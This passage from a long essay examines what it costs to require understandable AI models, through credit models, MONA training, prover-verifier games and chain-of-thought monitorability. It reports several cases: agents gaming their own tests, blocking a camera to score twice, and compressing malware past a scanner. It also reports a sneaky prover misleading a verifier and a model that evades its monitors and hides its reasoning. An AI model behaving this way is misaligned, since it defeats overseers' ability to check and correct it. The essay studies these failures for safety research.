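Predicting the average for everybody would give an error of about 0.130. Against that baseline, the unconstrained model explains 28% of the variation in repayment, the lender's simple model 15%, and the complex model with the targeted summary 21%. Allowing only simple models therefore loses nearly half of the predictive power, while the targeted summary loses about a quarter and nearly closes the approval gap. The paper's introduction wrongly gives 1 point as the amount by which the simple model reduces the gap, when it is the gap that remains.

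The comparison puts simple models at a disadvantage, though. A logistic regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0955, close to the boosted trees, so nearly all of the loss came from the limit of five variables. Even a logistic regression on a single commercial credit score did better than the five-variable model, with an error of 0.1031. Neither model is understandable, since nobody can keep 518 weights in mind and the commercial score itself summarises many facts. But these results suggest that a well-chosen model with a few dozen variables might have come close to the boosted trees. Blattner and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten and twenty variables, and the complex models stayed ahead, but the simple model was a linear regression each time. They didn't try the GAMs and optimised trees that Rudin recommends.

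In the second test, the regulator was concerned about defaults in a recession. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 people whose card applications lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would default in the bad state of the economy and none in the good state. The lender gave the bad state a weight of 20%, and the regulator gave it 100%. The regulator's error in the bad state was 0.1752 with her preferred simple model and 0.1555 with a complex model under a targeted summary. With the agnostic summary it was 0.1564, almost as low, because the variables that predict default in general also predict it in a recession.

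They conclude that both sides gain from the complex model, which is true if the alternative is a simple model chosen by the regulator. With the lender's weights, the lender's error was about 0.131 under the targeted summary and 0.142 with the regulator's simple model. But it would have been 0.123 with a simple model of the lender's own choice, so a lender might well prefer a rule that requires a simple model but lets the bank choose which one.

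In the first test, the targeted summary almost eliminated the approval gap, but about 40% of the gap in average scores between the groups remained (0.040, down from 0.101). A lender could also use those scores to set interest rates. The lender in the model isn't trying to get around the rule, but a less honest one could use the 513 other variables to do so.

Most importantly, the regulator has to know in advance what she and the lender disagree about. A bank regulator often does, because she can name likely conflicts such as racial disparities or losses in a recession. Anna doesn't, because she would think of the hulls only after seeing a plan that ruins them. Blattner and colleagues' method is good for conflicts she can already list, but their condition favours the simple model when the disagreement is too complicated to describe.

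### Investors who want an economic reason

A fund that tests a thousand worthless signals on past prices at the usual 5% threshold will find about fifty that seem to work. The fund selects signals by past performance but wants future returns, and luck makes the two differ. Many funds therefore also require an explanation of why a signal should work, for instance that it picks out stocks that investors avoid because those stocks do badly in recessions. In terms of performance, this requirement is worth having if it rejects more lucky signals than good ones.

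There is some evidence that having an economic reason for a trading signal adds little to its predictive power. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann searched 29,000 accounting ratios for any that had predicted returns, without asking why, and compared them with signals that academics had published. Both groups kept about half of their predictive power after the original period, and published signals backed by a theory of risk did no better. This may be because people are good at thinking of reasons after they have seen a result.

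AQR, a large quantitative fund manager, had long wanted an economic rationale for its signals. Its co-founder Cliff Asness told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the firm had handed more of its decisions to machine learning. An economic rationale is still useful when a strategy starts losing money, because knowing why the strategy had worked helps the firm judge whether it will work again.

Bryan Kelly, who leads machine learning at AQR and teaches at Yale, provided much of the academic case for complex models. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argue that models with more parameters than observations can predict returns better than simple ones. They turned 15 standard predictors of the American stock market into as many as 12,000 by taking sines and cosines of random combinations, then fitted the model to just 12 months of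 data at a time, with a penalty on large weights.

The paper argues that a richer model can get closer to the true relationship, while the penalty keeps its forecasts from swinging too wildly, even though such a model might seem likely to fit noise. In the paper's tests, a strategy of buying more or less of the market according to the forecasts did better as the model gained parameters.

Stefan Nagel of the University of Chicago disputes what the model learned. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025), he shows that with thousands of parameters and only 12 months of data, the forecast is a weighted average of those months' returns. The months when the predictors were most like today's get the most weight. Because predictors change slowly, those are mostly the latest months, so the forecast amounts to a bet that recent returns will continue, a strategy known as momentum.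 The bets also shrink when the predictors are volatile.

Nagel then ran the method on artificial data in which returns tended to reverse. It built the same momentum strategy and performed badly. If he is right, the good results came from a strategy that happened to suit the American market, and an investor could have had most of them from a rule that can be stated in one sentence. Requiring an understandable strategy in that experiment would have sacrificed almost no performance, and the investor could also have seen from the explanation when not to use it.

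Kelly and Malamud have defended their position. Nagel's criticism applies most directly to the experiment with short training windows. It doesn't refute their mathematical result, but it leaves open whether real markets meet its conditions. Complex models have done better with more data. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Shihao Gu, Kelly and Dacheng Xiu predicted the returns of thousands of American stocks over decades, and found that trees and neural networks in some cases doubled the performance of leading strategies based on regression. They traced the gain to interactions between predictors, which simple regressions miss. A fund that required a separate economic reason for each signal would have trouble using those interactions, even if it could explain every signal.

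## Training an agent to use only strategies its overseer can foresee

Banks and funds mostly apply their rules to models that are already built, and reject any they can't justify. An owner can also build a comprehension requirement into training, so that the AI gains nothing by learning strategies its overseer wouldn't foresee. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to do this.

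Farquhar and colleagues start from the point that human experts understand only some of the strategies an agent could learn. AlphaGo showed that reinforcement learning doesn't limit an agent to those strategies. Many researchers try to expand the range that overseers can understand by giving them better tools. Farquhar and colleagues instead train the agent so that it has no incentive to go beyond that range.

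### From the whole future to a single step

Reinforcement learning divides a task into steps. At step i the agent is in a situation sᵢ, takes an action aᵢ and receives a reward r. Ordinary training looks for the policy that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the task, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Because later rewards count, training strengthens an action that earns nothing now if it leads to a high reward afterwards. That is how an agent learns to plan, and also how it can learn to prepare a reward hack.

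Suppose Anna rewards her AI each month for low repair bills. In January the AI changes the form crews use to report damage so that it no longer includes small leaks. The change earns no reward in January, but the bills are lower from February on. Ordinary training gives the January change credit for all the later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because the agent needs at least two steps to gain from it. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself.

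Training can remove the credit by counting only the first term, r(sᵢ, aᵢ). The new form then earns nothing and training doesn't reinforce it. But an agent trained like this would also have no reason to sign a fuel contract that costs money in January and saves money for the rest of the year. So Farquhar and colleagues add a second reward, and the agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Anna can see why the fuel contract will pay off, so she approves it. She can't see what the new form is good for, so she gives it no extra credit, even if she doesn't suspect that it hides leaks.

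The same reasoning applies to attempts to get past a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by emailing malicious software, until a scanner that checks outgoing code catches it. If the developers use the scanner's results in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA gets no reward for compressing the code, because the overseer has no reason to think compressed code is better.

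Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent acting under this objective has an incentive to influence its present situation, its immediate reward and the approval, but not any later situation or reward. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step. The proof also covers only the incentives that training creates. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah warn that the steps leading to a harmful plan might each look best to people, or that an agent might pursue long plans for reasons that didn't come from the reward.

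### Writing tests and then code

The main experiment imitates an owner who relies on an AI to help measure the AI's own work. The agent, a Google language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, received short programming problems in ordinary language. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote the program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

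Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in ten runs each. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the reward for the program back to the step where the agent wrote the tests. The researchers also ran each program on good tests the agent had never seen, to measure how well it really worked.

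The agent given ordinary training earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on the hidden tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned any list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinarily trained agent often wrote ten copies of one test and a program that always gave the same answer.

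If R is the measured reward and V is the result on the hidden tests, the comprehension cost was negative here. But Farquhar and colleagues built the task so that reward hacking would occur and be easy to see. The experiment therefore shows that MONA can improve results when the score is easy to game, but gives little evidence of how often that happens in real work.

It is also not obvious why MONA worked. Filan (2025), who interviewed the MONA researcher David Lindner, pointed out that ten copies of an easy test are all correct, so they should earn as much approval as ten varied tests, and nothing in the objective steers the agent away from them. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably rated varied ones higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the agent didn't tend to write trivial tests before training. The team hadn't tried a reward for correctness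 alone. So MONA removes a reason to cheat, but the overseer still has to rate the good step at least slightly higher than the bad one, or the result depends on the agent's habits before training.

MONA also didn't prevent hacks within one step. In some runs the agent wrote a program with a separate rule for each test, which passed all the tests without solving the problem. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to notice and fix, because the agent has fewer options within one step and can't first reach a situation unfamiliar to people.

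In another experiment, the agent had to judge loan applications without using a forbidden piece of information. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without that information, while an agent given ordinary training used it and scored higher.

### Looking further ahead

Both of these tasks had only two steps. To study longer ones, Farquhar and colleagues used a toy four-by-four grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera to block its view, then push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

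To set the approval, the researchers computed the best strategy for doing the task as intended. A move's approval was the reward that a player using that strategy could expect afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help such a player, so it earned no approval. The researchers then varied the horizon, the number of steps whose rewards count in training, from 1, which is MONA, to the full 50, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

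With a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where this took few steps. At long horizons, it always blocked the camera.

Real overseers make mistakes, so the researchers also added random errors to the approval. When the errors were large, agents with short horizons failed at the task because they didn't look far enough ahead to make up for the poor advice. But the horizon at which agents started blocking the camera hardly changed, because it depends on how many steps the trick takes. Lindner estimated that agents with horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps could still do the task without blocking the camera. He told Filan that the errors did much less harm than he had expected.

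When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. An owner can't apply this result directly because she doesn't know how many steps the easiest trick takes, so she would have to use a low estimate.

The researchers also tested whether MONA works only because the agent never discovers the trick. They started training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA still taught it to push in a single box. This makes it more likely that the changed incentives matter, not just which strategies the agent happens to try.

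Random errors are a mild test, though, because they favour no particular kind of plan. Anna might instead consistently underrate plans that involve a small port. Lindner thinks a somewhat longer horizon can make up for some such biases, but he is more concerned about a bias that happens to favour the preparations for a hack.

The approval in the grid also came from a player who already knew how to do the task perfectly. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, replaced that player with a learned overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which is not peer-reviewed. The overseer consisted of two simple models trained on examples. One predicted the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and the other predicted the probability that it would cheat. The approval was the difference between the two.

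| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (original team's data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval (original team's data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent didn't cheat but usually failed at the task. It may have had too little practice, since Heath trained it for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath admits that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most settings had only one run, and AI agents carried out part of the work. Heath's overseer also learned from examples of cheating, whereas MONA is attractive because an overseer needn't recognise cheating at all.

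### Where the approval comes from

If Anna based her approval on what happens after each step, she would make fewer mistakes, but the agent would again learn strategies she could not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues tried something like this in the loan experiment. They let a fixed copy of the model finish the task after the agent's first step, and used the result as approval for that step. The agent went back to using the forbidden information, because its first step was again rewarded for what came later, even though the fixed copy had taken the later step.

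They list six ways to produce approval, which they expect to become less safe roughly in this order:

- The overseer asks whether the step would help her if she had to finish the task herself.
- She predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on, without seeing what it does next.
- She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers.
- She finishes the task herself in a simulator and scores the result.
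- The AI finishes it in a simulator and she scores the result.
- The AI finishes it in the real world and she scores the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect that the overseer's own prediction of how useful the step will be is often the right choice, and the main coding and loan experiments used approval of that kind. A prediction market is riskier because traders may correctly forecast a high reward without considering whether the AI will get it in a way the owner would accept.

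Filan described the danger more generally. An overseer won't approve a step if she doesn't see that it leads to a high reward, and she will reject it if she sees the whole path and the path is bad. But she will approve it if she foresees the reward and not the method. If the AI proposes a new company structure, for example, Anna might correctly predict that it will make money without noticing that it does so by shady means. Better foresight can therefore make her a worse overseer, at least for a while. Lindner thought this kind of partial foresight was less likely than the other two cases, but agreed that it could happen with prediction markets.

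The plan therefore relies on the overseer's foresight, so the performance lost by requiring understandable plans depends on how good that foresight is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals what an expert could earn from the resulting situation onward, the agent does at least as well as the expert. This is because the agent can always take the expert's action and departs from it only when another action scores better. They also prove that if the approval equals what the best possible player could earn from there, the agent finds the best plan and loses no performance.

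Suppose Anna's port plan is the one worth 90 million. It loses 10 million in the first eight months, and the AI can then earn 100 million from the position it has built. If Anna took over at that point, she could earn only 50 million. If her approval is based on what she could do herself, sending the ships to the minor port scores −10 + 50 = 40 million. Her best understandable plan scores 60 million, so training steers the AI to that plan, and the comprehension cost is 90 − 60 = 30 million.

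If Anna instead judges how useful a step will be given that the AI will take the later steps, she can approve moves she wouldn't have thought of. Lindner says he often recognises a good research proposal that he couldn't have come up with himself. The AI could also explain its idea before she decides. MONA can therefore require only that she understand a plan once she sees it, not that she could have predicted it. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent argue for its own step makes single-step reward hacking more likely. And Anna can't follow the port plan even after an explanation.

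### What it costs and how long a step should be

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less observed reward than ordinary training "almost by definition", because only ordinary training maximises total reward. They think Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, though Filan, who follows computer Go, points out that strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. The researchers accept losing brilliant plans that nobody understands in order to avoid harmful ones. They still expect such agents could become much better than people. Lindner hopes they would be good enough to automate AI safety research, but doesn't claim they would match the best agents ordinary training could produce.

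To measure the loss in performance, Filan proposed training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, then seeing how far the trained program surpasses the amateur one.

The owner can also adjust the trade-off by changing the length of a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the longest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely shorter than the time the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. If Anna's AI gets its reward monthly, the port plan starts with eight months of losses, and the later profit counts toward the reward only if she foresees it. If the AI gets its reward every two years, the profit arrives within the step, and the AI can learn the plan without anyone foreseeing it. But it can also learn to skip hull repairs that come due in the third year.

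Longer horizons usually make an agent more capable and give it more room for hacking, but Farquhar and colleagues describe a small example in which a slightly longer horizon makes the agent do worse. The agent chooses between two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. If it looks one step ahead, it picks the first path and ends up with 91. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9, picks the second path and ends up with −91. It needs to look three steps ahead to choose the first path again. The example is contrived, but it shows that lengthening the horizon a little doesn't always improve the agent.

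For chatbots the cost is probably small, because developers already train them largely on people's ratings of single replies, which Lindner describes as close to MONA. The cost arises with agents that take many actions. Lindner suggests that developers could let such an agent work for an hour and then ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the final result. This requires many more judgements, which he expects to cost more than the method saves in computing.

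### Whether the advice of 2025 still holds

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Those systems could do only limited harm, and developers could usually notice reward hacking and correct the reward. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, but made an exception for owners who can't accept even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. In a comment on the blog post, one of the team added that there wasn't much serious reward hacking yet, so most developers probably wouldn't want to use MONA.

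The advice depends on the stakes and on how well people can spot hacking, so it will stop applying to some owners sooner than to others. In 2026 it probably still fits a coding assistant whose work people test thoroughly before using it. It fits much less well if an agent works unattended for days or, as in the coding experiment, produces part of the evidence its owner uses to judge it. By June 2025, Lindner was already saying that people were building far more agents than when his team began, and that training them on multi-step tasks had become easier.

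An owner who decides that the risk now justifies MONA has little evidence of how much performance she would lose. Lindner said realistic demonstrations were the main thing his team had hoped for but not achieved, and the core team has since moved on to other work. She could limit the loss by using MONA only where she distrusts the score used to train the AI. Anna can measure exactly how much fuel a ship burns, so she could use ordinary training for the AI that sets the ship's speed and keep MONA for ten-year plans, where the harm may come after the last reward.

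## Making a model's answers and reasoning readable

MONA limits the strategies an AI has reason to learn. An owner can instead train the AI to write more clearly about its strategies. She might want to read the AI's answer, such as its written case for the port plan, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. The chain of thought can run to hundreds of pages.

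A clear answer helps Anna judge whether a plan is good, and the chain of thought may show her what the AI was trying to achieve. Suppose the chain of thought for the port plan includes a remark that the hull repairs come due only after year ten. Anna could reject the plan because of that remark, without following any of the forecasts.

### Training a strong model to convince a weak one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, studied how readable a model's answers to grade-school maths problems are. In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. The OpenAI researchers first trained a GPT-4-family model, rewarding it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several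 ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on the problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones an owner most needs people to check.

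To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues turned training into a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weak one, the verifier. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing as the prover's. The prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier rates highly, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be wrong.

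Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a mix of solutions that includes those from earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles.

Both models return to their starting point each round, and only the mix of solutions changes. A trick that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another. Training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier.

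The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. If a solution scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover gets 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong, and the sneaky prover gets the reverse. Any solution that the small verifier model scores at or below average gets −1, even if it is correct, so the game works as a kind of comprehension requirement with the verifier as overseer. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. It worked worse, perhaps because the two roles developed different styles and the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

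By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, and people could check its solutions just as well. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, and OpenAI reports that the game kept half of that prover's gain in accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% without it, which would mean that the model started at about 40%. The 20-point gap is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it learns to give answers that a weaker checker can verify.

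An owner who acts on every answer loses those 20 points. If she checks answers first, the better choice depends on how much a wrong answer hurts her. Suppose she gains 1 from acting on a right answer and loses L from acting on a wrong one. On 100 problems, the unreadable model gives her 80 − 20L if she can't tell which answers are wrong. The readable model gives her 60 if she spots and discards every mistake, so it is better whenever L is more than 1. Real checkers miss some mistakes in readable solutions and catch some in unreadable ones, so the break-even L would be higher.

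The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder to judge. In an early round, it multiplied 9 by 5 and got 36. In a later one, its arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly made one person in a word problem five times as old as another. Checkers still labelled most of these solutions correctly, but their accuracy fell in later rounds. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws that Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so training it to write clear solutions also taught it to write clear wrong ones.

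The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the two models were the same size, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They say they may not have found the best settings for these cases.

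They tested only one set of fairly easy problems, and they needed the right answers to train either model, which nobody has for port plans. They also point out that some correct judgements are hard to justify in words, such as recognising someone's face.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated how much accuracy a model loses when its solutions are made readable, because they trained the model to reach the answer and persuade the verifier in the same text. They suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best and a second could rewrite the solution for a reader.

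Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried this with small open models. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's text to convince a weaker verifier while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator, which knew the right answer, tried to get wrong answers past the verifier. Kim and Lee also ran their own version of the ordinary game. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

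| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

With translation, the model solved about one fewer problem per thousand. The ordinary game lowered accuracy by nearly 35 points, far more than at OpenAI, but the comparison is rough because Kim and Lee changed several details of the game and stopped it after four rounds. They also say the helpful prover may have done badly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

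They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and the example they print gives some reason to doubt that people would. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The translator's final version calculates that 126 books were lent today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final version has the same working but gives the answer as 126. To tell which is right, a reader has to add the two numbers herself.

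The translator must also keep the solver's answer when that answer is wrong, which happens on 43% of the problems. Its task is then the same as the sneaky translator's, as Kim and Lee note in their proof. Their training reward is negative if a translation of a wrong answer convinces the verifier, but any translation that scores average or below gets a flat −2. With four attempts per problem, a convincing translation gets at least about −1.7, so the translator still gets a higher reward by being convincing.

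It is less clear whether a translation has to reflect how the solver found the answer. Kim and Lee call their translator faithful, but they mean only that its final answers match the solver's, which they did 99.8% of the time. The translator is instructed to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward does not measure whether it does.

This hardly matters for a maths problem, because if every step is valid, the proof is good however the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify that a solution is correct, from explainability, which accounts for how the model reasoned. They think correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

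A business plan is different, because no written case can prove that it will work. Anna has to trust many of the forecasts, and her trust depends partly on why the AI chose the plan. A translator could write an accurate case for the minor port, citing savings on fees and fuel, but leave out that the plan scored highest because it skips the hull repairs. This problem is close to Rudin's objection to explaining an opaque model with a simpler one that imitates it. If Anna keeps the solver's working, though, she can have somebody read that too.

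### Why developers leave the working alone

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by about 40 researchers from AI companies, research institutes and universities, makes the case for reading a model's chain of thought. It gives two reasons why the chain of thought can be informative. The first is that hard problems force a model to write things down. A transformer passes what it reads up through a fixed stack of layers, probably about a hundred in today's leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as text and reads it again, so any reasoning with more steps than the stack allows must go through the chain of thought. The model could in principle give the words private meanings, but it learned from human writing and tends to use them in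 the ordinary way.

The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This tendency is less dependable, since further training can easily change it.

Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and don't grade its written reasoning, so training puts little pressure on it to look good. Models have written in their reasoning that they were about to cheat on a test, or that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators relied on records of the agents' reasoning to reconstruct what had happened. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the investigations, said it would have been much weaker without these records.

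A developer could train the chain of thought directly to make its steps sounder, shorten it, or remove offensive passages that would embarrass the developer if users saw them. But Korbak and colleagues warn that the text may then describe less faithfully how the model reached its decision. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, some of whom also signed the joint paper, used the term "monitorability tax" for the benefits a developer gives up by not training the chain of thought directly.

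Korbak and colleagues suggest other sacrifices a developer might make to preserve monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing and why. The developer might go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability drops during training, or decide against a new architecture. But the researchers think a developer could reasonably train the reasoning steps if doing so made the model much safer and the chain of thought only slightly less informative.

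### What readable reasoning costs

The main reason to shorten a chain of thought is to reduce computation. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how much information shortening removes and how much of it a developer can recover. Their scale combines two properties that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had proposed. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. An AI judge rates each from 0 to 4, and the monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a chain that does badly on either gets a low score.

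Anwar and colleagues first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. They then trained it again with a reward for chains of thought that say more about the answer that follows. For each question, the model writes several chains with an answer to each. The reward for a chain z and its answer o is

log P(o given z) − log (average of P(o given each chain for that question)),

divided by the length of the answer. Suppose there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is zero, because reading the chain tells nobody anything about the answer.

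A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so the training also penalises changes in which answers follow from a given chain of thought. The training focuses on the least informative chains and needs no labels for good or bad behaviour.

| Questions | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Lost score regained | Savings in length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
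| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Making the reasoning readable made the chain somewhat longer, but the model's results on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved after the second round of training. Michie and Johnston's point about machines getting cheaper applies well to the extra computation that a longer chain requires.

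The scores deserve some caution because they come from an AI judge and were near the top of the scale throughout. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can read smoothly and still skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. A strong judge may not notice the missing steps, but Anna would be unable to follow the reasoning without them.

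OpenAI found a similar tradeoff in measurements it published in December 2025. Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and a developer can often replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model performs as well and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing in total.

Readable reasoning sometimes comes with a larger loss in performance. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) followed small models through training and found only a weak, inconsistent link between ability and monitorability. In one model, monitorability rose with ability in maths but often fell as ability rose in other fields. Training only on following instructions made that model highly monitorable but much worse at its tasks. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result mainly shows that developers can't count on getting both ability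 and monitorability.

### A less readable model in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and acknowledged that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's documentation, which reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so shorter answers alone don't explain the drop. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to.

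OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests suggested that the model behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flagging relied partly on the chain of thought, a less informative chain would also have lowered the count. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be weighed alongside the limits of monitoring.

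OpenAI has said it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a limit, but Gizmodo notes that it hasn't said what the limit is. An owner who insisted on Sol's level of monitorability could have kept using Sol and given up whatever Astra does better. Treating that loss as the comprehension cost would overstate it, just as Anna's fallback to her old route does, because OpenAI might have been able to train a more readable Astra that was nearly as good. Nobody outside the company can tell how good it would have been.

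### Reasoning outside text

Some newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A looped transformer passes its last layer's output back through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. The intermediate results are vectors, lists of thousands of numbers that researchers don't yet know how to read as thoughts. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* stresses that the looping happens separately for each word, so the model still writes text after each set of loops.

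The technology publication The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used a method of this kind, called recurrent depth, in Astra. According to Fortune (2026), the method takes less computing per prompt, and part of the model's reasoning no longer appears in words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he said that the longest sequence of computing steps in the company's most advanced models, including Astra, is less than twice that of GPT-4. He agreed that monitoring is getting harder, but said the reasons are unrelated to the architecture. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the difficulty to the models' growing ability.

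Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also doubts that loops are the only concern. Reusing layers adds hidden computation before each word, just as adding ordinary layers does, and it doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model without loops. If he is right, refusing looped models would only partly protect the chain of thought, and an owner would have to monitor how much any model can work out without writing it down.

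Redwood Research has proposed a measure, opaque serial depth, to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without putting it into words. The organisation wants AI companies to disclose how much of this reasoning their architectures allow. Outsiders can also test which questions a model can answer correctly without writing out any reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten sets of short questions this way, while an earlier model, GPT-5.5, did so on four. Problems that once required a model to write out its reasoning may therefore no longer do so.

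There is less evidence on how much performance a developer would lose by refusing loops. In a small research model with 3.5 billion weights, more loops improved results on grade-school maths, while results on easier questions stopped improving after a few. This shows that unwritten reasoning can help, but measuring the performance lost under a rule against it would require a comparison with an equally good model that uses the same amount of computing for written reasoning.

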